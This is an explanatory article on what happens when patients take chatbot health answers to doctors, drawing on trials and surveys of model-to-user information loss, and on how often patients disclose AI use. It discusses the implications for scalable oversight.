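# When non-experts carry AI claims to experts: evidence from medicine and what it means for scalable oversight

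## What does it mean for a non-expert to carry an AI claim to an expert?

Patients, litigants and amateur programmers now ask AI chatbots questions and take the answers to a doctor, a judge or a software maintainer, who has the training to catch mistakes that the person asking would usually miss. Medicine has the longest record of this practice, because patients brought website printouts to their doctors for about two decades before chatbots could answer medical questions. The practice matters for AI safety because many plans for limiting AI mistakes end with a check by a competent human, and here that human gets the model's output second-hand.

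In an invented but ordinary case, a woman gets a severe headache while clearing the lunch table. Two hours later she tells a chatbot that she has had a terrible headache since lunch, that light hurts her eyes and that she feels sick. She leaves out that the pain reached its worst in under a minute, because she does not know this matters. The reply gives migraine as the most likely explanation, suggests a painkiller and a dark room, and includes a warning that a headache which peaks within minutes needs emergency care. That afternoon she tells her doctor that she looked it up, that it's a migraine, and that she would like something stronger than ibuprofen.

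The model's answer was reasonable given what she typed, but she had left out how quickly the headache came on, which is the detail the doctor needs most. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells doctors to establish how fast an unexplained severe headache came on and how long it took to peak. A headache that peaks within one to five minutes is a warning sign of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. She led with severity, but *Other primary headaches* (Bahra, 2020) concludes that severity does not help with the diagnosis. It also concludes that doctors cannot reliably tell the harmless form of sudden headache from the dangerous one on clinical grounds, so every patient with a sudden headache needs investigation. The doctor also needs to know when the headache began, because head scans are most accurate in the first six hours.

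The case has four steps:

1. **Description.** The user describes the problem, choosing details without knowing which of them count.
2. **Answer.** The model responds to that description.
3. **Relay.** The user passes something on, which may be the full answer, a summary or a single word.
4. **Judgment.** The expert decides whether what she has heard is right and what to do about it.

The woman is a *lay intermediary*, a non-expert who takes a model's claim to an expert. The *relayed claim* is what she tells the doctor. It may differ from what the model said, and here it leaves out the word "likeliest" and the warning about emergencies. The doctor is the *expert checker*, who can judge whether the claim is right.

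Mistakes can enter at any of the steps, and the doctor can't tell from the claim alone where one occurred. A patient may say "It's a migraine" because the model made an error, because she described her symptoms badly (a randomized study at Oxford measured how much goes wrong between people and models), or because she left out the model's caveat. In this case, a single question about onset would correct the mistake. A doctor who follows the guideline will ask it whatever the patient says she has, but one who takes "migraine" as settled may not.

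### What the intermediary carries

The woman brought a proposed answer and a request for action. She could have brought only a question, such as whether this might be something worse than a migraine. Each gives the expert a different job.

Non-experts who bring a question leave the judgment to the expert, and doctors tend to speak well of this. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) quotes Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, who loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions than they used to have". In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a qualitative study from South Korea, a psychiatrist described a patient who talked problems over with a chatbot, summarized the conversations in the clinic and asked for the doctor's opinion. The psychiatrist thought this was a good use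 of a short appointment. But a question can still assume part of the answer, as "Which migraine drug is best?" assumes the diagnosis.

A proposed answer is true or false, and the expert can test it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on psychiatric patients who use chatbots, gives the example "ChatGPT says that I have bipolar disorder". A clinician may not welcome this at the start of an appointment, but the patient has said what the claim is and where it came from.

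Requests for action are harder to judge because the claims behind them may be unstated. The same review gives the hypothetical example of a patient who opens with "I need lithium". That request depends on a diagnosis, a belief that lithium suits it, and an assumption that nothing in the patient's history rules the drug out. The patient may state none of this, so the psychiatrist has to reconstruct it before she can judge it. Sometimes the patient has already acted, and the doctor is reviewing a decision after the fact. Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, has had patients use chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol medication, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

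Surveys that count patients who "bring AI information" put all of this under one heading, which is worth remembering when the numbers come.

### Two other paths

An expert can also consult the model herself. A doctor who types in the headache case will include the speed of onset and read the whole reply, so the model gets a better description and no patient has to relay its answer. The model may still be wrong, and she may rely on it too much. Those problems are serious but different from the problems of relaying a claim, so results from doctors using AI do not automatically apply to doctors hearing about AI from patients. In mental health care, AI claims may well reach the appointment more often through the patient than through the clinician. *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health*, a scoping review, found that clinicians used chatbots mainly for administrative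 tasks, summaries, brainstorming and general information, and seldom for diagnosis or treatment planning. The same clinicians often met patients who had used a chatbot to interpret symptoms or prepare for the appointment.

On the remaining path, the user acts on the AI's claim without any expert hearing of it. Tiffany Davis, a Texan whom Swenson and Sanders interviewed, usually asks ChatGPT whether something is serious before she books an appointment. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey in which 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, about four in ten of those who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a clinician. Nor did more than half of those who had asked about their mental health,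 though many people in both groups presumably had no need to.

This makes it harder to rely on experts to notice what models get wrong. If a model wrongly tells the woman with the sudden headache to rest at home, and she does, no doctor hears the claim, at least until she gets worse. If it wrongly sends a healthy man to the clinic, the doctor sees the mistake the same day. Because advice that errs towards too little care tends to keep patients away, doctors' impressions of how chatbots fail come from a sample weighted towards errors of too much care, however carefully they look at each case.

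People also move between the paths. In the Gallup survey, 56% of recent users had turned to AI *after* seeing a doctor, so they were describing the doctor's advice to the model.

### Scalable oversight and the route to the checker

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. That work can include proofs, programs and diagnoses, and a supervisor who approves whatever looks convincing will approve convincing mistakes. The methods therefore give the supervisor help, such as a second model that looks for flaws or two models that argue opposite sides. A patient with a chatbot's diagnosis is in much the same position. In a May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), 44% of US adults were "not too" or "not at all" confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. The most obvious source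 of help for such a patient is a doctor.

Relying on an expert to check a model's claim assumes that she knows the subject and will take the trouble. It also assumes that the claim will reach her in close to the form the model gave it, with enough of the surrounding facts to judge it. If a patient tells an excellent neurologist only "I've got a migraine," she is checking a different claim from the one the model made. Giving her a hundred complete transcripts and counting the errors she finds would be a good test of her ability, but it wouldn't measure how many errors she catches in ordinary practice, when only her patients have read the transcripts.

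### How common the practice is

The polls agree fairly well on how many Americans ask AI about health. KFF surveyed 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information in the past year. Some used it for more than one purpose, with 29% of all adults asking about physical health and 16% about mental health. KFF's May poll of 2,480 adults found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 found 25%, which Swenson and Sanders describe as use within the previous 30 days.

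The number who then take the answer to an appointment is much less certain. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked AI about physical health later followed up with a clinician, or about 17% of all adults. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had done research with AI before seeing a doctor, or roughly 15% of adults. These people could have relayed a claim, but neither figure shows how many did. Some will have kept quiet about the chatbot, and others may have changed what they said without mentioning it. Gallup also found that 46% of users said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider.

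*先问AI再看医生* ("Ask AI first, then see the doctor"), a 2026 article in the business newspaper 经济观察报, reports that 69.7% of 1,333 respondents to a Chinese survey take AI advice to their doctor. China Youth Daily's survey centre ran the poll with an online questionnaire company, and 92% of respondents had used AI for medical questions, so the sample probably leans towards keen users. The figure does not show that nearly seven in ten patients bring an AI answer to a given consultation, as the article infers, because people who take AI advice to their doctor may not do so at every visit.

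Company figures are larger but less specific. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* puts the January figure at 230 million. The total includes questions about healthier routines, lab results and preparing for appointments, and OpenAI does not break it down. The company does now advertise relaying ChatGPT's output to clinicians, and it quotes an early user who makes summaries to share with a physical therapist.

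*Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* is a vendor survey from Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software, and it gives no sample size beside its results. It reports that 42% of patients say they frequently or very frequently bring AI-generated information to appointments, while 60% of clinicians say their patients do so. The two groups seem to have answered different questions. Patients reported on bringing information to appointments. According to the chart's description, clinicians reported on patients who "arrive having done their own health research" with AI tools, which could include patients who never mention that research.

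An independent survey of physicians gives a lower figure. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia in January and February 2026. Two thirds had met a patient who used AI for health information in the past six months. Of those physicians, 21% said that patients frequently or always presented such information, 55% said sometimes, and the rest said rarely. The 21% amounts to about 14% of the whole sample. The questionnaire circulated on WhatsApp, LinkedIn and similar channels, so this is also a convenience sample.

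Even if they were asked identical questions, patients and clinicians would report different frequencies, because a patient answers for a handful of visits a year and a doctor for thousands. If one patient in twenty-five mentions a chatbot, a doctor who sees twenty-five people a day hears about one daily and may reasonably call that frequent, while the other twenty-four patients truthfully say they never do it. A count of relayed claims per hundred visits would be more useful, but none of these surveys provides one. In the commentary *Patient use of AI chatbots*, Hutnyan (2026) writes that researchers know "next to nothing" about patients who take AI into their own hands. That understates what is known about how many people ask AI, but it is closer to the truth about what happens in the consulting room.

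### Where the medical comparison stops

A doctor cannot rely on the transcript alone. The doctor needs to check whether the patient can bend her neck without pain, may need to scan her head, and needs to know her medical history and what she wants. When a scan finds an aneurysm that has not burst, for example, NICE lists the person's preferences among the factors that should guide treatment. The patient provides evidence as well as relaying the model's claim, and her request for action carries weight of its own because she has a right to take part in decisions about her care.

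Experts in other fields are often in a different position. A mathematician who receives a proof has the whole proof in front of her, and the person who sent it may have nothing to add. Medical findings could therefore mislead in either direction when applied elsewhere. They may make it look safer than it is for non-experts to carry AI claims to experts, because a doctor can set the claim aside and examine the patient. They may also make it look worse than it is, because someone has to describe a headache in words before a model can respond to it, whereas a programmer can paste an error message in full.

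The two roles can also interfere with each other. A patient who has just read that migraine throbs and comes with nausea may start to describe her headache in those terms, and the doctor may then take her description as independent support for the diagnosis. How often this happens is unknown. The risk is probably greatest in psychiatry, where so much of the evidence is the patient's own account. *The Parallel Consultation* warns that a chatbot may have given patients new interpretations of themselves that the clinician doesn't know about.

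## What is lost between the model and the person using it?

To bring a doctor a good answer from a chatbot, a patient first has to get one and recognize that it is good. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical cases and asked what was wrong and what to do about it. Most had an AI model to help. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

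### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten cases of the kind people face at home, with causes ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Each case gave the symptoms, a sketch of the person's life and a medical history, including some irrelevant details. The doctors revised each case until all three agreed on the right *disposition*, or course of action, from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged these lists into an answer key.

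Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used an AI model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants did up to two cases each, until every group had produced 600 answers. For each case, they chose a disposition and then named all the conditions they thought relevant. Their list counted as correct if at least one condition matched the answer key, so extra guesses carried no penalty. The design is close to what AI safety researchers call *sandwiching*, in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do and experts grade the result.

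For the conditions, the results can be followed from the model to the user:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole case and names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than any of the AI groups. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users, and they were more likely to name a serious one. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate at more than 40%.

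The loss is smaller for dispositions, partly because the models were less accurate on them to begin with. Alone, the models chose the right disposition in 56.3% of cases on average. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group and roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, a mistake doctors are least likely to hear about.

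The user's list of conditions is a fair stand-in for a relayed claim, although no doctor took part in the final step of this experiment. The list is what she would have told a doctor who asked what she thought was wrong. Only 38.7% of the listed conditions were in the answer key, so a doctor who doubted one of them would have been right more often than not.

The headline comparison probably overstates the gap somewhat. A longer list of conditions is more likely to contain a match, and users listed 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when they worked alone, that explains part of the fall from 94.9%.

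### Facts that never reach the model

In conversation with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, 26 percentage points less than when they read the whole case. The models had the same medical knowledge in both settings, so the difference comes from what users typed and how the models responded.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Others narrowed the conversation with closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

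Users often know they may be leaving something out. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), an interview study of 15 people who ask chatbots about their health, participants said they worried about whether their wording was good enough. Four tried to remember what doctors had asked at past appointments, such as when a symptom started and how bad it was, and used those questions as a checklist. This is sensible, but the checklist only covers questions a doctor has already asked them.

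Doctors find the missing facts by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. If most of the information needed for a diagnosis comes from the history, a model that answers from an incomplete history misses a lot of useful information.

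The woman with the lunchtime headache was modelled on a case from the Oxford study. Two participants given that case told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to seek emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested migraine and a rest in a dark, quiet room. Following that advice could be fatal for someone with a bleed around the brain.

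Bean and colleagues treat this pair as evidence that models respond inconsistently to similar messages, and Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, says nobody knows why the small change mattered so much. But the change would matter to a doctor too, because "suddenly" describes the speed of onset, which NICE tells doctors to establish. Most people who write such messages do not know this, so the two look nearly identical to them. The model is still partly at fault, because a doctor who heard "terrible headache" and "stiff neck" would have asked how the headache began.

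Some of the loss came from faults in the model's replies, not from missing facts. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, once "pre-eclampsia" and once "Saudi Arabia". One user received part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

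### Right answers that users do not pick

More was lost after the model answered than before. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most half that proportion of users named one at the end. Some of those users will have thought of the condition without the model's help, so the share who saw a right answer and dropped it may be larger than the gap between these figures. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in the Oxford results largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. The figures do not support this, because the success rate fell by about 26 points when users described the case and by at least another 34 when they chose from the model's answers.

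The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were in the answer key. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given users about the same accuracy. Their actual picks were right 38.7% of the time, so their judgment added very little. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models also contributed to this failure. About two in three of their suggestions were wrong according to the doctors' answer key, and the models left the choice to users, who were the least able to make it. A user who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones will be right about as often as the suggestions are, so a model that made fewer bad suggestions would help her even if her judgment never improved.

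For an expert who later receives the user's list of conditions, the shortening of the list matters as much as the choice of what to keep. A user who gave the doctor the whole conversation would have passed on a relevant condition about 69% of the time, along with one or two wrong ones. When users shortened the list, they were nearly as likely to drop a right answer as a wrong one. They had no incentive to shorten it, since the researchers had asked for every relevant condition and did not penalize mistakes.

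*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial in which participants did not have to describe the case to the AI. The researchers took cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and entered each one in full into ChatGPT. The trial's 600 participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, once before reading the output and once after. Their accuracy was 54.8% before reading ChatGPT's reply and 54.2% after. Participants who instead read results from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, improved from 53.2% to 64.5%.

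The Ada result shows that laypeople will change their minds when given advice, often for the better. It is less clear why ChatGPT's advice did not help. It may not have been much better than what participants already thought. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models chose the right level of care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time and laypeople 47.3% to 62.4%, so the ranges overlap. The form of the answers may also have mattered. In interviews that accompanied the trial, some people complained of generic responses or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information.

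Some evidence suggests that laypeople have trouble telling a good medical answer from a mediocre one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the three models, while the laypeople rated them all favourably and about equally. Among ChatGPT's answers, those the physicians judged more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ten people is a very small sample, but *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 802 adults, likewise found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings of a chatbot and those of its users.

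### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions from MedQA, the most widely used set, choosing those that mentioned the conditions in their ten cases. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. But a model's score on a topic barely predicted how well people did when they used that model on the matching case. In several instances a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the case.

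When a model is tested on a medical exam question, someone who knows medicine has already chosen the facts, put them in the right terms and narrowed the possible answers to a handful. A user would otherwise have to do this work herself. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) shows an exam question beside some real searches. One of the searches is "How do I get rid of my headache?", while the exam question is a long paragraph that includes the patient's pulse, blood pressure, reflexes and eye movements.

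Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions of the second kind to four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians judged between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers problematic, depending on the chatbot, and between 5% and 13% unsafe. One fault they looked for was failing to ask for critical information, such as whether a woman with "period bleeding" had already gone through menopause. Only one physician judged the answers to each question. The rates cover only first replies, because the chatbots had no chance to continue the conversation.

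Simulated patients are meant to fix this by testing a model in conversation. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing every patient. They gave it the case and instructed it to use everyday language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, both well above the human results.

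The simulation did not show which cases real users would find difficult. If it had, it could have been useful even with consistently high scores. Simulated users' scores on a case had no relationship to real users' scores for conditions, and only a weak one for dispositions. The simulated users also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten runs reached the right disposition or all ten missed it. One likely reason is that telling a model to act as if it knew no medicine does not remove its medical knowledge. It can still mention the symptom that matters and recognize the right suggestion, which real users found hard.

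### Newer models and real symptoms

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now several generations old, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance. A newer model could ask for the missing facts and offer fewer wrong suggestions. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so the evidence on whether the gap has narrowed comes from studies that each cover part of the path.

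The participants also were not ill, which could bias the results in either direction. A written case already describes the symptoms, while a patient has to notice what she feels and put it into words. But a patient can answer questions that the written case does not cover, and she has more reason to try hard than someone paid £2.25.

Breda and colleagues at Google ran the largest study of people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot. One version used Gemini 2.0 Flash with little instruction beyond keeping to health topics, and let users decide what to say. The other four asked users for more information, some with a list of standard medical questions and others with questions the model chose. For the 1,228 participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers compared it with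 the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses.

The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let users lead. The versions with standard questions included the reported diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and the versions that chose their own questions included it in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who read the same transcripts did worse than the chatbot, but they could not ask any questions. Participants reported the diagnoses themselves, so some will have been wrong or out of date, and fewer than one in ten participants reported one.

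This is good evidence that a model can ask questions to recover much of what users leave out. People may also prefer to be asked. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 users rated a chatbot that asked for context first as more helpful than the standard model it was built from. Yet Breda and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation.

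We can learn less from their study about the larger loss in the Oxford results, because they scored the chatbot's list rather than what participants took from it. With a list of five, users still have a lot to choose from. If the correct diagnosis was fourth on the list, the participant counts as a success even if she told her doctor about the first.

Other tests of newer models involve no human users. A study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (2026) adds that ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that many of the failures came from Ramaswamy and colleagues' question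 format, which forced a choice between four letters and allowed no clarifying questions. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

Across 17 cases and five models from late 2025 and early 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found 63.6% accuracy in the exam format and 70.1% with messages in a patient's style. The gain is modest and still leaves three in ten recommendations wrong. Language models wrote the messages under clinical direction, so the study tested how newer models handle plain language, not how they handle real people. If a forced choice held the Oxford models back in the same way, their advice in their own words would have been better than their 56.3% suggests, and the loss on dispositions would be larger than it looks.

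The gap has therefore probably narrowed in cases where the model decides what to ask. None of these newer studies measured what users concluded, so it is unknown whether today's users are better at picking out the right answer.

### What web search did for patients

Another objection to the Oxford study is that its control group also had help, so the study cannot show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. This does not affect the losses between model and user, which come from comparing each model with the people who used it. And for most patients, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, which researchers had tested earlier.

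Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, gave 5,000 US adults a case of fewer than 50 words and asked for up to three possible diagnoses and a level of urgency. Participants then searched the web and answered again. The share who included the right diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%, while the share who correctly judged whether the problem could wait more than a day stayed at about 74%. After an average of 12 minutes of searching, 85% kept their original diagnosis. Of those who changed it, 478 went from wrong to right and 268 from right to wrong.

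Before they searched, these participants diagnosed emergencies less accurately than minor complaints (40.4% against 67.4%) but judged the urgency of emergencies more accurately (87.0% against 69.3%). People can often tell that something is seriously wrong without knowing what it is, so a patient who arrives with the wrong diagnosis may still have been right to seek care.

Only one of the search studies used real patients, and it found no clear benefit. *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye et al., 2019) recruited 300 people with new, minor symptoms in the waiting rooms of two Baltimore emergency departments. A third searched with Google's health features on, a third searched with them off, and a third did not search. The researchers compared the three diagnoses each patient thought most likely with the clinician's. At least two matched for 27.0% of patients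 who searched with the features on, 28.3% of those who searched with them off and 23.8% of those who did not search, differences small enough to be due to chance. The searches were short, with a median under four minutes, and nearly half of all the patients had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived, which would have made any benefit harder to detect.

The trial also counted how many patients brought up their findings during the visit, which the surveys of AI use did not. Two thirds of the 300 patients had just searched online at the researchers' request, but only 13 of the 300 told the clinician about anything they had found. In nine of those 13 cases, the patient asked about a diagnosis the clinician was already considering.

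## Do people say that a claim came from AI, and what does that do to trust?

Patients often tell doctors what they found online without saying where they found it, and early evidence suggests that they do the same with chatbot answers. The doctor then doesn't have the claim's *provenance*, the record of where it came from, which for an AI answer includes the model, the question and the full reply. Leaving out the source also matters after the appointment, if the doctor disagreed with what the patient had read and the patient has to decide which to believe.

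### Five ways to bring up a search

Tan and Goonawardene (2017), in *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, reviewed 18 studies of *internet-informed patients*, people who look up health information online before they see a clinician. The most detailed account of what such patients do in the consulting room comes from one of the 18, a Swiss study by Sommerhalder and colleagues (2009), who interviewed 32 patients and 20 physicians. The patients described five approaches, which leave the doctor knowing very different amounts:

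| What the patient does | Does the doctor hear the claim? | Does the doctor learn the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a printout | Yes | Yes |
| Asks extra questions | In part | Usually not |
| Suggests a diagnosis, test or treatment without naming the source | Yes | No |
| Silently checks the doctor's advice against the findings | No | No |
| Avoids the subject | No | No |

Patients had sensible reasons both for sharing their own information and for keeping it to themselves. Some brought printouts because they wanted the doctor to appraise them critically. Patients also asked extra questions to sort out contradictions between the doctor's view and their own, and suggested a diagnosis to test their own interpretation. Those who checked silently did not want to interrupt the doctor's reasoning.

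Two British studies in the review suggest that patients prefer the less open approaches. In one, the 31 users of health websites liked to ask questions based on their searches without mentioning the internet. In the other, 47 patients with questions about hormone replacement therapy or erectile dysfunction usually did not tell the practitioner directly that they had looked anything up.

Survey estimates of how many patients raise their findings at all vary widely. Among people who had searched online, 25% of Italian adults had discussed the results with their general physician, while 72.5% of outpatients at a Saudi clinic had done so with their doctors. *Consulting “Dr. Google”* (Arruda, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at 47% for patients at a university hospital in São Paulo in 2019. The samples and questions differ too much to average the figures. All three surveys asked about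 discussing the information, which a patient can do without saying it came from the internet, so the share who named their source may be lower.

### Why patients keep quiet

In Tan and Goonawardene's review, the most common reason for not mentioning internet research was fear of seeming to challenge the doctor. Patients thought the doctor might feel criticized or insulted, and cancer patients in Taiwan were especially careful not to give offence. Some had learned this from experience, such as Australian men with prostate cancer who reported that some specialists discouraged questions based on internet research and made them feel like problem patients. Others watched how the doctor behaved before deciding whether to say anything.

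A second group felt embarrassed. They doubted that they could judge what they had read, and were unsure how to explain it or relate it to their own condition. The remaining reasons were that patients ran out of time, forgot, or didn't think the information was important enough to mention.

Embarrassment is a problem when we rely on doctors to catch mistakes, because it stops people who know they need help from asking for it. In one US survey, people who rated themselves very good at judging online information were more likely to take it to their doctor. In another, patients who had trouble understanding or trusting what they found were no more likely than others to ask their doctor about it. Doctors may therefore hear more from confident patients than from confused ones, even though confidence is weak evidence that a claim is right.

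Older adults in Toronto said they had been more likely to speak up if a relative was in the room, if an advertisement had told them to ask their doctor, or if the doctor raised the subject first.

### The same silence with chatbots

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in Türkiye who had been diagnosed with cancer in the previous six months and had used a chatbot since. Some had told their doctors about using it. The doctors mostly reacted well or neutrally, and one replied that he used such tools himself, but one man said his doctor threw a sheet of paper down in front of him and told him that ChatGPT should examine him. Other patients brought what they had learned to the appointment without saying it came from a chatbot, because they expected the doctor to dismiss them or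 feel disrespected.

The interviewer was an oncologist who treated some of the participants. Patients who hide chatbot use from doctors may also have hidden some of it from him, so the study could understate how often patients hide it.

The largest count of disclosure comes from Poland. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 adults, whom they recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 428 (82.5%) answered "No" when asked whether they had told a physician about it, and 62 (11.9%) answered "Yes". The people who answered "No" could give several reasons:

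| Reason | Share of those who answered "No" |
|---|---|
| Fear of a negative reaction from the physician | 87.9% |
| Not wanting to undermine the physician's authority | 72.7% |
| The physician did not ask | 30.4% |
| Did not think it important | 29.2% |
| No time | 16.4% |

Patients gave much the same reasons for hiding web searches. Wójcik and colleagues warn against reading 82.5% as the share of patients who conceal AI use from their doctors, because the survey never confirmed that a visit took place. Some respondents may have had no doctor to tell because a chatbot had persuaded them to stay at home. This is probably not the main reason so many answered "No". People who had never skipped a visit on AI advice gave that answer about as often as people who had (82.7% against 79.2%), and most gave reasons to do with how a doctor would react. The sample is a more serious weakness, since two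 thirds of respondents were under 45 and the respondents as a whole were probably more interested in AI than most Poles.

The Polish results also suggest that some doctors receive requests without knowing that AI prompted them. Of the 880 respondents who had used AI for health, 551 had asked for extra tests, a second opinion or both. Only 519 of the 880 answered the question about telling a physician, so at least 190 of them must have made such a request. Since only 91 of the 519 gave any answer other than "No", at least 99 people had made a request and also said they had not told a physician about the AI, though not necessarily on the same occasion.

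Few young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell a trusted adult. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a national survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, of whom 19.2% had asked a chatbot for such advice. Among those users, 63.3% had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, a category that included parents, teachers and physicians. Respondents who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, but no more likely to have told anyone. The disclosure comparison included only 184 users, so it could have missed a fairly large difference.

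Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health. About half of these users, or 18% of all adults, do so to get information on matters they are uncomfortable talking about. People are presumably less likely to tell a doctor about a chatbot's answer on one of these matters than about its answer on knee pain.

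Two company surveys give lower figures than the Polish one. According to Phreesia, which sells patient check-in software, 48% of people who use AI for health do not tell their doctor what the chatbot said. Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports that just over one in five patients have hidden AI use from a doctor. The wording may explain much of the gap, because patients who forgot or were never asked have not told their doctor but have not hidden anything. None of the surveys shows how often patients relay an AI claim without naming its source, as some patients in Türkiye did.

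### When the model helps to describe the symptoms

A model can also influence the evidence a patient gives. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of how they used AI models and what happened when they saw clinicians. Eighteen said a model had helped them describe their symptoms accurately and clearly. Models also reminded patients to bring old test results and to write down changes between visits.

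Much of this help is probably good for diagnosis, especially in hospitals where appointments last only a few minutes. One patient learned to tell the doctor about changes in the fluid from her wound. If the woman with the lunchtime headache had learned from a model to report how fast the pain came on, her doctor would have had the most important fact at once.

But a patient who learns from AI what to report may also learn what to expect. One participant with an ear problem learned from AI that typical symptoms of otitis media, a middle-ear infection, include discharge and buzzing or muffled sounds. She began to suspect she had it and asked her doctor. He asked whether she was sure she had heard an obvious popping sound, and when she said yes, he looked again and confirmed the diagnosis.

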